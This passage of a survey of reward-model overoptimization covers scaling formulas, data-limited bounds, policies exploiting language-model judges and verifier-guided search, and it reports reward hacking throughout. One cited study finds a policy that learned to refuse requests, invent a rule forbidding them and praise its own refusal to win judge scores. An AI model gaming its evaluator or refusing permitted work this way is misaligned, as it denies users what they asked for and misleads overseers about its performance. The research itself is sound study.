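best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several shapes on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong at the start of training.

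The peak of the best-of-n curve is where its derivative, α − 2βd, equals zero. This gives

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), R = α²/(4β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches when n is about 150. The curve is symmetric about d = 2, so gold reward is 0.75 both at 1 nat, which takes about six samples, and at 9 nats, which takes about 22,000. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With these coefficients, someone who can measure gold reward has plenty of warning that they are drawing too many samples.

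For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives

log d = α/β − 1, KL = e^(2(α/β − 1)), R = β·e^(α/β − 1)

Here the ratio of α to β appears in an exponent, so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. In the best-of-n formula, the same cut moves the peak only from 1 nat to about 1.6. (All these coefficients are illustrative, and a given reward model has different ones for each method.)

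The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of d. Reinforcement learning needs a larger rise in proxy reward to get the same early improvement in gold reward, but its gold reward reaches a higher peak.

Results for individual prompts are less regular than the averages. A 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model thus scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", which is a reason not to treat its scores as a fully reliable measure of answer quality.

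### What a better reward model buys

Larger reward models had a lower β with both methods, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size. With a larger reward model, the policy therefore improved at much the same rate early on but kept improving for longer. Gao and colleagues interpreted the fall in β as a smooth improvement in robustness.

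More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found a less clear pattern for the amount of data than for model size.

Aouad and colleagues looked for that pattern. They show that the gain in gold reward is at most σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), so either the divergence budget K or the number of comparisons M limits the gain, whichever gives the lower bound.

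A policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, K, limits how much its average gold reward can improve. To do better than the initial average, the policy has to concentrate on answers that were rare before training, which increases K. If gold rewards under the initial policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats allows an average improvement of at most σ√(2K).

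The bound from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Under the model's assumptions, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy's best option is therefore the best compared answer that suits the prompt. A fraction p of all answers suit the prompt, so at most about 2pM of the compared answers do. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which leads to the limit involving log(1 + 2pM).

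Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when both budgets are large. With M comparisons, an experimenter can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them completely. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer. The factor is about √2 because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M.

Under this law, the divergence budget should be roughly log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves improvement unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. If pM is 1,000, the data limit is 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 5,400 samples, and the ceiling is 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would support about ten times as many samples but raise the ceiling only to 4.5σ. Nobody can observe p directly, so the budget is hard to set in practice.

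To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

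For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies, it explained 98.9% and 97.2%. Diminishing returns to data are clear, but the square root is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log M) when about a third of the labels were randomly flipped to imitate inconsistent judges. With clean labels, statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies.

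The experiment also differs from the theory, in which comparisons are informative only about the answers they include. Every test answer in the experiment was new, so the whole gain came from the reward model's ability to generalize, which the theory represents only through p. The good fit is therefore encouraging, but it does not confirm the mechanism in the proof. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of answers rather than training any policies.

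The law also doesn't predict whether a policy's gold reward will stay level or collapse past the data limit, because it only sets a ceiling on the gain, which is flat from there. Aouad and colleagues' proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable suggests why some policies decline. It uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Under this proxy, a policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so more optimization never hurts. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from the ways a trained reward model differs from this ideal, such as extrapolating too confidently to unfamiliar answers.

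### Does a larger policy make it worse?

Gao and colleagues found that using a larger policy barely changed how far it exploited a reward model's errors. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold rewards, which indicates how far it had exploited the reward model, was also almost the same. Results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence, meaning it had moved less from its initial policy.

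Increasing the policy from 100 to 500 times the size of its reward model did not worsen overoptimization, but shrinking the reward model while keeping the policy the same size made the decline start earlier. If the ratio of their parameter counts were what mattered, both changes should have worsened overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier work that treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy models the human demonstrations it learned from better, so on this view its size improves the prior without increasing the optimization pressure on the reward model. The fact that the errors belong to the reward model may also matter. If a small and a large policy write overrated answers about equally often at the start, the same KL divergence can make those answers about equally common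 in both.

They were cautious about the result because two policy sizes cannot establish a trend and neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

An experiment earlier in 2022 had more worrying results. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in an Atari game and in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. They wrote nine reward formulas, each wrong in a known way, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

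One of the four involves cars merging onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the formula rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge the car they control, which slows the surrounding traffic a little. Larger networks learn to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed goes up because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumber those waiting to join, but the passengers in the stopped car remain stuck.

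Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In the Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have exposed most of these failures, since it usually remained positive even after training.

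The other four formulas caused no such decline. One of them rewarded the Atari agent for keeping its plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents generally flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose as well. A flawed reward does damage only if the strategies that raise it most are bad and the agent can find them.

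This may reconcile Pan and colleagues' results with those of Gao and colleagues. In the highway simulation, a larger network learned a strategy that the smaller ones had not. In the language-model experiments, the smaller policy could already write answers that its reward model scored too highly, so a larger policy had no obvious new way to exploit it. On this reading, size could make little difference over a wide range and then a large one when it allows a policy to learn a new strategy. Another difference is that Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training.

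### Language-model judges as rewards

Developers now often prompt or train a language model to evaluate answers. This evaluator can be much more capable than the reward models of 2022, but so can the policy trained against it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a result close to Gao and colleagues' in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their policies answered medical questions, and a fairly weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which items on a checklist each answer satisfied. Every 25 training steps, they took the items for which a policy had newly earned credit and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this share rose from 39% to 65%. For policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, it also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

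Changing the judge had a much larger effect. When the 7-billion-parameter policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the more accurate judge was still improving at the end.

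Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested relative scale more directly by asking whether exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the judge alone. Wang trained policies of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on the school math problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues. The judges did not see the correct answers. After 100 to 150 steps, Wang measured the increase in the rate at which each judge accepted wrong solutions, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. A value of 1 means the judge accepted every wrong solution.

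| Judge | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Replacing the smallest Qwen judge with the largest cut these values by more than half. Tripling the policy's size changed them much less, and not always in the same direction. Many of the wrong solutions were fluent but contained an ordinary mistake. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

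Wang had also chosen two pairings in advance to separate the explanations. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge has over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap between judge and policy determined how soon exploitation occurred, it should have taken at least as long with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Instead, the policy trained against that judge reached Wang's threshold for exploitation 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the gap explanation, but the study covers only 12 combinations of judge and policy, too few to separate the explanations statistically. It also doesn't test a judge clearly weaker than its policy, the case that most concerns people worried about relative scale. Accuracy never detectably improved under any judge, so the runs show exploitation without the initial rise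 that Gao and colleagues saw.

In another experiment, larger policies did start getting worse sooner, at least with one type of judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better of two stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. When the training judge reasoned before answering, the largest policy reached the highest gold rating but peaked at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge answered without reasoning, larger policies simply reached higher ratings.

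These results do not necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same KL divergence instead of the same step. The largest policy may have peaked at a smaller divergence, or it may have reached the same divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues' KL records are not reliable enough to determine which happened. A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps faces the same danger in both cases.

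Raychev and colleagues also found that the judge with the best test accuracy is not always the best one to train against. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced a lower peak than judges that answered directly. One reasoning judge produced better policies earlier in its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than later, at 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust, but this does not seem to carry over to these judges. A judge's size does not reliably predict how much it will be exploited either. Among Wang's judges of 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, the measure of exploitation ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

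A policy can also overtake its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while its reward continued to rise, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A policy trained on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached about 77%. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the policy exploited it sooner. They did not vary the strength of the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would have exploited the same judge faster.

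Greater capability can also reduce exploitation, because a stronger model is better able to earn the score by doing the task properly. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see and on hidden tests. Weak and strong models both pass nearly all the visible tests, but strong models do better on the hidden ones. The gap between their two scores is therefore smaller, though still above zero for the best models. This trend is only suggestive because the models differ in more than capability, but it fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy starts with better answers and has less to gain from its reward model.

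Even so, a large evaluator is not necessarily safe from a small policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three policies of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, with the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the training judges gave scores without reasoning, larger ones generally raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but even judges with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the decline. With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps.

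Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about a fifteenth the size of the gold judge. They found that it had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that prohibited exactly that request, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. The gold judge kept rewarding this even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to rule it out. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another judge the policy had never trained against, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Anyone relying on the gold score to detect overoptimization would have concluded that training was going well.

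## Searching against a learned verifier at inference time

A system can also optimize against an evaluator while answering a question, without changing the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling uses the evaluator to choose among finished answers. Other search methods use a verifier to guide every step of the reasoning, which can exploit the verifier's errors much more strongly.

### From best-of-n to tree search

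An outcome verifier scores a finished solution, while a process verifier, often called a process reward model, scores each step. Developers can train an outcome verifier, like the one for the school problems, using only final answers, but a process verifier needs labels for individual steps, which are harder to get. Developers can pay people to label the steps, or they can have the policy finish a partial solution many times and use the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer as the label. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the label is 0.75.

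In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first tried a process verifier trained on human labels and found that it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled steps, while their own policy was a version of PaLM 2. They switched to automatic labels based on their own policy's attempts.

The study's best-of-n method added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. If one solution ending in 12 scores 0.9, and two ending in 15 score 0.6 and 0.5, the method returns 15. This reduces the influence of a single overrated solution but doesn't help when many solutions share the same mistake.

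Beam search uses the verifier to score incomplete solutions. With 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, the policy writes 16 possible first steps and the verifier scores them. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, and the policy writes four possible second steps for each, which makes 16 candidates again. This continues until the solutions are complete, and the system then chooses among them as in best-of-n.

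Lookahead search adds a simulation to the scoring of each step. The policy continues for a few more steps, and the verifier's score at the point it reaches is used to evaluate the original step. Monte Carlo tree search also simulates ahead, but it explores partly at random and can return to branches it had set aside.

Beam search can raise the probability of a particular solution far more than best-of-n, which can multiply it by at most n. With n candidates, beam width w and solutions of s steps, each surviving partial solution gets w continuations in every round after the first, so a particular solution can become up to n·w^(s−1) times as likely. For 16 candidates, a width of 4 and ten steps, that limit is about 4 million, compared with 16 for best-of-16. A solution comes close to the limit only if the verifier ranks it near the top at every step, which a consistent bias in the verifier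 could cause.

A system can also give the verifier more influence without drawing more samples. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) studies a method that weights each solution by the policy's probability for it times the verifier's score raised to a power α. If the verifier overrates a solution by a factor of 1.5, the solution gets 1.5 times its proper weight at α = 1 and about 5 times at α = 4. A large α therefore makes sense only if the verifier is reliable.

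### What fixed weights change

Search can exploit a verifier's error only if the policy samples an output that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes how a single symbol or a generic opening phrase can make language-model judges accept wrong answers. Suppose a policy would answer a math problem with a lone colon once in a billion attempts. Best-of-1,000 sampling would then encounter this flaw on about one question in a million. Reinforcement learning would also be unlikely to find the flaw at first, but if it did, it could make the colon the policy's standard answer.

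Search also starts over with each question, so best-of-n is no better at finding the verifier's errors after a thousand questions than it was at the start.

This protection is weaker if the policy receives the verifier's feedback and revises its answer. The weights are still fixed, but later attempts are no longer independent draws, so the policy can adapt within a single question. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated answers can accumulate false acceptances in such a loop.

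### The acceptance ceiling

The simplest way to use a verifier is to sample until it accepts an answer. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability c, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. On each draw, the probability of a correct answer that passes is ct, and the probability of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − c)f. A rejection changes nothing, because the next draw has the same probabilities. The answer that finally passes is therefore correct with probability

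accuracy = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

The budget does not appear in this formula. Drawing more samples raises the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If a policy is right 10% of the time (c = 0.1), then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, of its accepted answers are correct. If it is right half the time (c = 0.5), that share is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The verifier multiplies the policy's odds of being right by t/f, which is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become even, and even odds become 9 to 1. For the weaker policy to reach 99%, t/f would have to be 891, so a verifier that accepted 90% of correct answers could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand.

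*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to measure how much a verifier can add to a policy. With a ratio of 9, a policy that is right 25% of the time gains 50 percentage points, while one that is right 90% of the time gains only 9 because it can gain at most 10.

For a limited budget of n samples, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result, which counts it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing:

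accuracy = (ct/a) · (1 − (1 − a)^n)

where a = ct + (1 − c)f is the probability that a draw passes. For the policy with c = 0.1, ten samples give 43% and 30 give 49.9%. Meanwhile coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, rises from 65% to 96%. The correct answers are there, but the verifier cannot reliably tell them from the wrong ones.

The formula applies to one question at a time. If c is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, the ceiling is about 74%, whereas using the average c of 0.5 would give 90%. Real differences in difficulty can be this large. In public data that Iyengar analyzed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

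A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the ceiling. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, while a lenient one accepts 95% and 30%. On an equal mix of correct and wrong answers, the lenient verifier is right more often, 82.5% of the time against 79%. But its ratio of true to false acceptance rates, t/f, is only about 3, compared with 30 for the strict one. For a policy that answers correctly 10% of the time (c = 0.1), the ceiling is 26% with the lenient verifier and 77% with the strict one. Drawing more samples can make up for false rejections but not for false acceptances. *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifiers based on language models tend to be lenient, with some exceptions.

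### Unit tests and the cost of being wrong

An early demonstration of the ceiling used programming tasks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the short set of tests supplied with each task. They then ran a much longer set of tests to check whether the program was correct. Unit tests are not a learned verifier, but the same formula applies to them.

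Models that were less accurate on a single attempt also had more wrong programs among those that passed. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. However, the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass, because a lower c alone lowers the ceiling.

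They also found that if a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten, even when generating attempts carries no penalty of its own. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number was at most five for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a probability c = 0.87 that a generated program is correct, and 42% are hard, with c = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the first program passes, it is correct with probability 84%. If the first fails and the second passes, the second is correct with probability 58%. After two failures, the task is almost certainly hard, and a third program that passes is correct only 42% of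 the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt isn't worth making.

Without that cost, accuracy levels off with more attempts but never falls, so sampling until acceptance does not produce overoptimization in the strict sense.

### How ranking can make results worse

When the system returns the highest-scoring candidate, accuracy can fall as n, the number of candidates, grows, because the winner comes from an ever narrower band at the top of the verifier's scale. Iyengar proves that accuracy converges to the share of answers with the highest possible score that are correct. If 90% of the answers that score 9 out of 10 are correct but only 20% of those that score 10 are, accuracy approaches 20% as n grows, however rare a score of 10 is.

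Cobbe and colleagues saw an early case in 2021, when performance declined beyond 400 samples. They got better results by taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions to choose the final answer. With 100 samples, using the top three to five solutions worked best, and with 3,200 samples, using about 30 did. Although high scores were generally informative, the highest-scoring solution was evidently not the most trustworthy choice.

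Their policy also had to give the verifier sufficiently varied solutions to choose from. Longer training on the example solutions generally improved the 6-billion-parameter policy's accuracy with one guess, but after the first few passes through the data, the number of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell, so they stopped after two passes. This is a reason not to judge a policy for search by its single-attempt accuracy alone.

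A theory of when best-of-n gets worse came later. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n relative to some better policy. The bound depends on two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the evaluator's scores on the original policy's outputs. The other is C, which measures how rarely the original policy produces the better policy's answers. If the better policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the original, then C = 1/c. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

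regret ≲ C/n + ε√n

The term C/n comes from the risk that none of the samples is good enough, so it shrinks as n grows. The term ε√n comes from the evaluator's errors. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as a single draw would, so the average error on the chosen output is at most √n times ε.

The two terms are equal when n = (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 samples, and each term is 0.1. At 10,000 samples, the error term reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the guarantee is worthless. If the evaluator had a tenth of the error, the terms would be equal at only 4.6 times as many samples. With a better policy, where C = 2, they would be equal at about 34 samples, and each would be about 0.06, provided the evaluator is just as accurate on that policy's outputs.

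Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases regret does grow in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound can't be improved much in general. But these are worst cases. When answers are simply right or wrong, the probability of missing every correct one falls exponentially with n, and a well-chosen n makes best-of-n nearly as good as any method can be. Choosing n is difficult because the point where results start to decline may differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues propose a more pessimistic selection rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

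The experiments vary the evaluator while holding the optimizer fixed. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, generated 8,192 answers per question, and each of four reward models was used separately to choose among them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percent, compared with the policy alone.

| Reward model | Parameters | School math | MMLU, math and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
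| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

On school math, the same search improved results with the three larger reward models but worsened them with the smallest. (Search with the smallest model also lowered results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but by about the margin of error.) A search that is too strong for one evaluator can therefore be fine for another. However, parameter count is only a rough measure of an evaluator's strength, since the 3-billion-parameter model clearly beat the 7-billion-parameter one on MATH.

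### Steering the reasoning step by step

In principle, checking every step can raise the ceiling a lot. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the policy gets each one right with probability 0.8, and one mistake ruins the answer. The solution is then correct 11% of the time. An outcome verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 raises this to 52%. If a process verifier has the same error rates on single steps, and the policy resamples each step until it passes, each step is correct with probability 97% and the whole solution with probability 76%.

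The advantage depends on the process verifier being as reliable as the outcome verifier. If the process verifier accepts 30% of wrong steps instead of 10%, only 45% of solutions are correct, which is a lower share than from checking the finished solution. The calculation also assumes that the process verifier's mistakes on different steps are independent.

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-n. In some cases the search found solutions that the verifier overrated, which either ended in repetitive steps with little content or were only one or two steps long.

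The effect depended on how hard the problem was for the policy. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, beam search got worse with larger budgets, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much. Snell and colleagues explain that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further optimization mainly amplifies the effect of spurious features on its scores. On harder problems, the policy rarely finds a correct solution without guidance.

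Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget. The paper attributes this partly to lookahead search being the most powerful optimizer, but the simulated steps also counted against its budget, which left it fewer candidates. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions without guidance. The tests used two 7-billion-parameter policies, with verifiers trained from the same models. The measure was coverage, which counts a method as successful if at least one of its finished solutions is correct. Both methods finished the same number of solutions, but beam search considered eight candidates at each step for every one it kept.

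On school math, search guided by a process verifier was more than 20 percentage points ahead with a single finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by a verifier trained on final answers fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems this second kind of search failed to solve. They had the policy complete each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and data, the search had one or more promising partial solutions at some step and discarded them all based on the verifier's scores. In most of their tests, selecting partial solutions partly at random worked better than always keeping the highest-scoring ones.

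The loss was greater on unfamiliar problems. With one policy, the search trailed repeated sampling by 24 points on the hardest MATH problems when its training had included problems of that level, and by 33 points when it had not.

This seems to conflict with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search is most useful on fairly hard problems, but the two studies scored repeated sampling differently. Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n, which uses the same verifier to choose one answer. Yu and colleagues gave repeated sampling credit for any correct solution it produced. On a hard problem, there may be only one correct solution among 32, and best-of-n may fail to choose it. Coverage is the right measure when something else, such as a program that checks formal proofs, can identify the correct solution with certainty. For a user who gets only one answer, Yu and colleagues'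 results overstate the disadvantage of search.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned verifier can turn a weak policy into one that reasons correctly with high probability. The verifier must be reliable over the whole process, including the steps the policy writes in response to earlier rejections, so a low error rate on a fixed set of solutions would not be enough to show this.

### Scaling the policy and the verifier separately

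The acceptance formula implies that a stronger policy should help unless its wrong answers become much more convincing. If the policy's chance of being right, c, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its odds of being right rise fourfold. The false-acceptance rate f would also have to rise fourfold, say from 0.1 to 0.4, to cancel the improvement.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured whether f rises. They used 14 language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both policies and verifiers. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each then judged a sample of the answers from all 15 models without seeing the reference answers.

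As policies became stronger, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of their correct ones. The higher acceptance rate for wrong answers generally narrowed the accuracy gap between strong and weak policies but did not reverse it. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, for example, the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 shrank by 76%.

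Iyengar found the same rise in false acceptances on three sets of programming tasks. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong when the model is weaker. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, 10% of the wrong answers from a policy with c = 0.3, and 20% of the wrong answers from a policy with c = 0.8. The stronger policy's errors are twice as likely to pass, yet 95% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 81% for the weaker policy. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar traces the rise to how the acceptance threshold is calibrated, which suggests that developers should recalibrate it whenever they change the policy.

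Using a stronger verifier helped less consistently. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions. This relationship was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty but largely disappeared on easy ones. On hard problems, checking improved only once the verifier's problem-solving ability passed a certain level. When the policy was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than a 7-billion-parameter verifier, and both helped little.

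A good enough verifier can still compensate for a very large difference between policies. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a search method chosen to suit it, outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A small policy that is right 30% of the time can overtake a large one that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt only if t/f exceeds 9.3. Stroebl and colleagues' weakest models could not catch up with GPT-4o because the short tests accepted too many of their wrong programs.

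### Which wrong answers verifiers accept

Many of the wrong answers that pass contain ordinary mistakes that the verifier doesn't check for. Stroebl and colleagues read ten wrong programs that had passed the short tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded decimals down to whole numbers. It passed because the short tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

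Language-model judges often miss the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If the judges made independent mistakes and each accepted half of all wrong answers, only 14% of wrong answers would be accepted by that many. When most judges miss the same kind of mistake, a majority vote can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct.

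A policy and its verifier can also share blind spots, particularly if one model serves as both. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that odds ratio, a model that rejected 2% of its correct answers would accept about 53% of its wrong ones.

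Two verifiers with the same overall accuracy can therefore have opposite effects. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), a verifier's verdict could tip a vote among sampled answers to programming problems. The researchers randomly changed some of a strong verifier's correct verdicts until it was only as accurate as a weaker one. When the verdict could decide the result, the degraded verifier still improved accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. The weaker verifier, whose mistakes tended to coincide with the panel's, lowered it by 24.5 points.

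The false-acceptance rate depends on both the policy and the verifier. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that developers must measure it on the policy's own wrong answers, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random or artificial errors and still miss the ones the policy tends to make. A rate measured with an older, weaker policy may also underestimate the rate for its successor.

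## The same mismatch in game playing, translation and actor-critic learning

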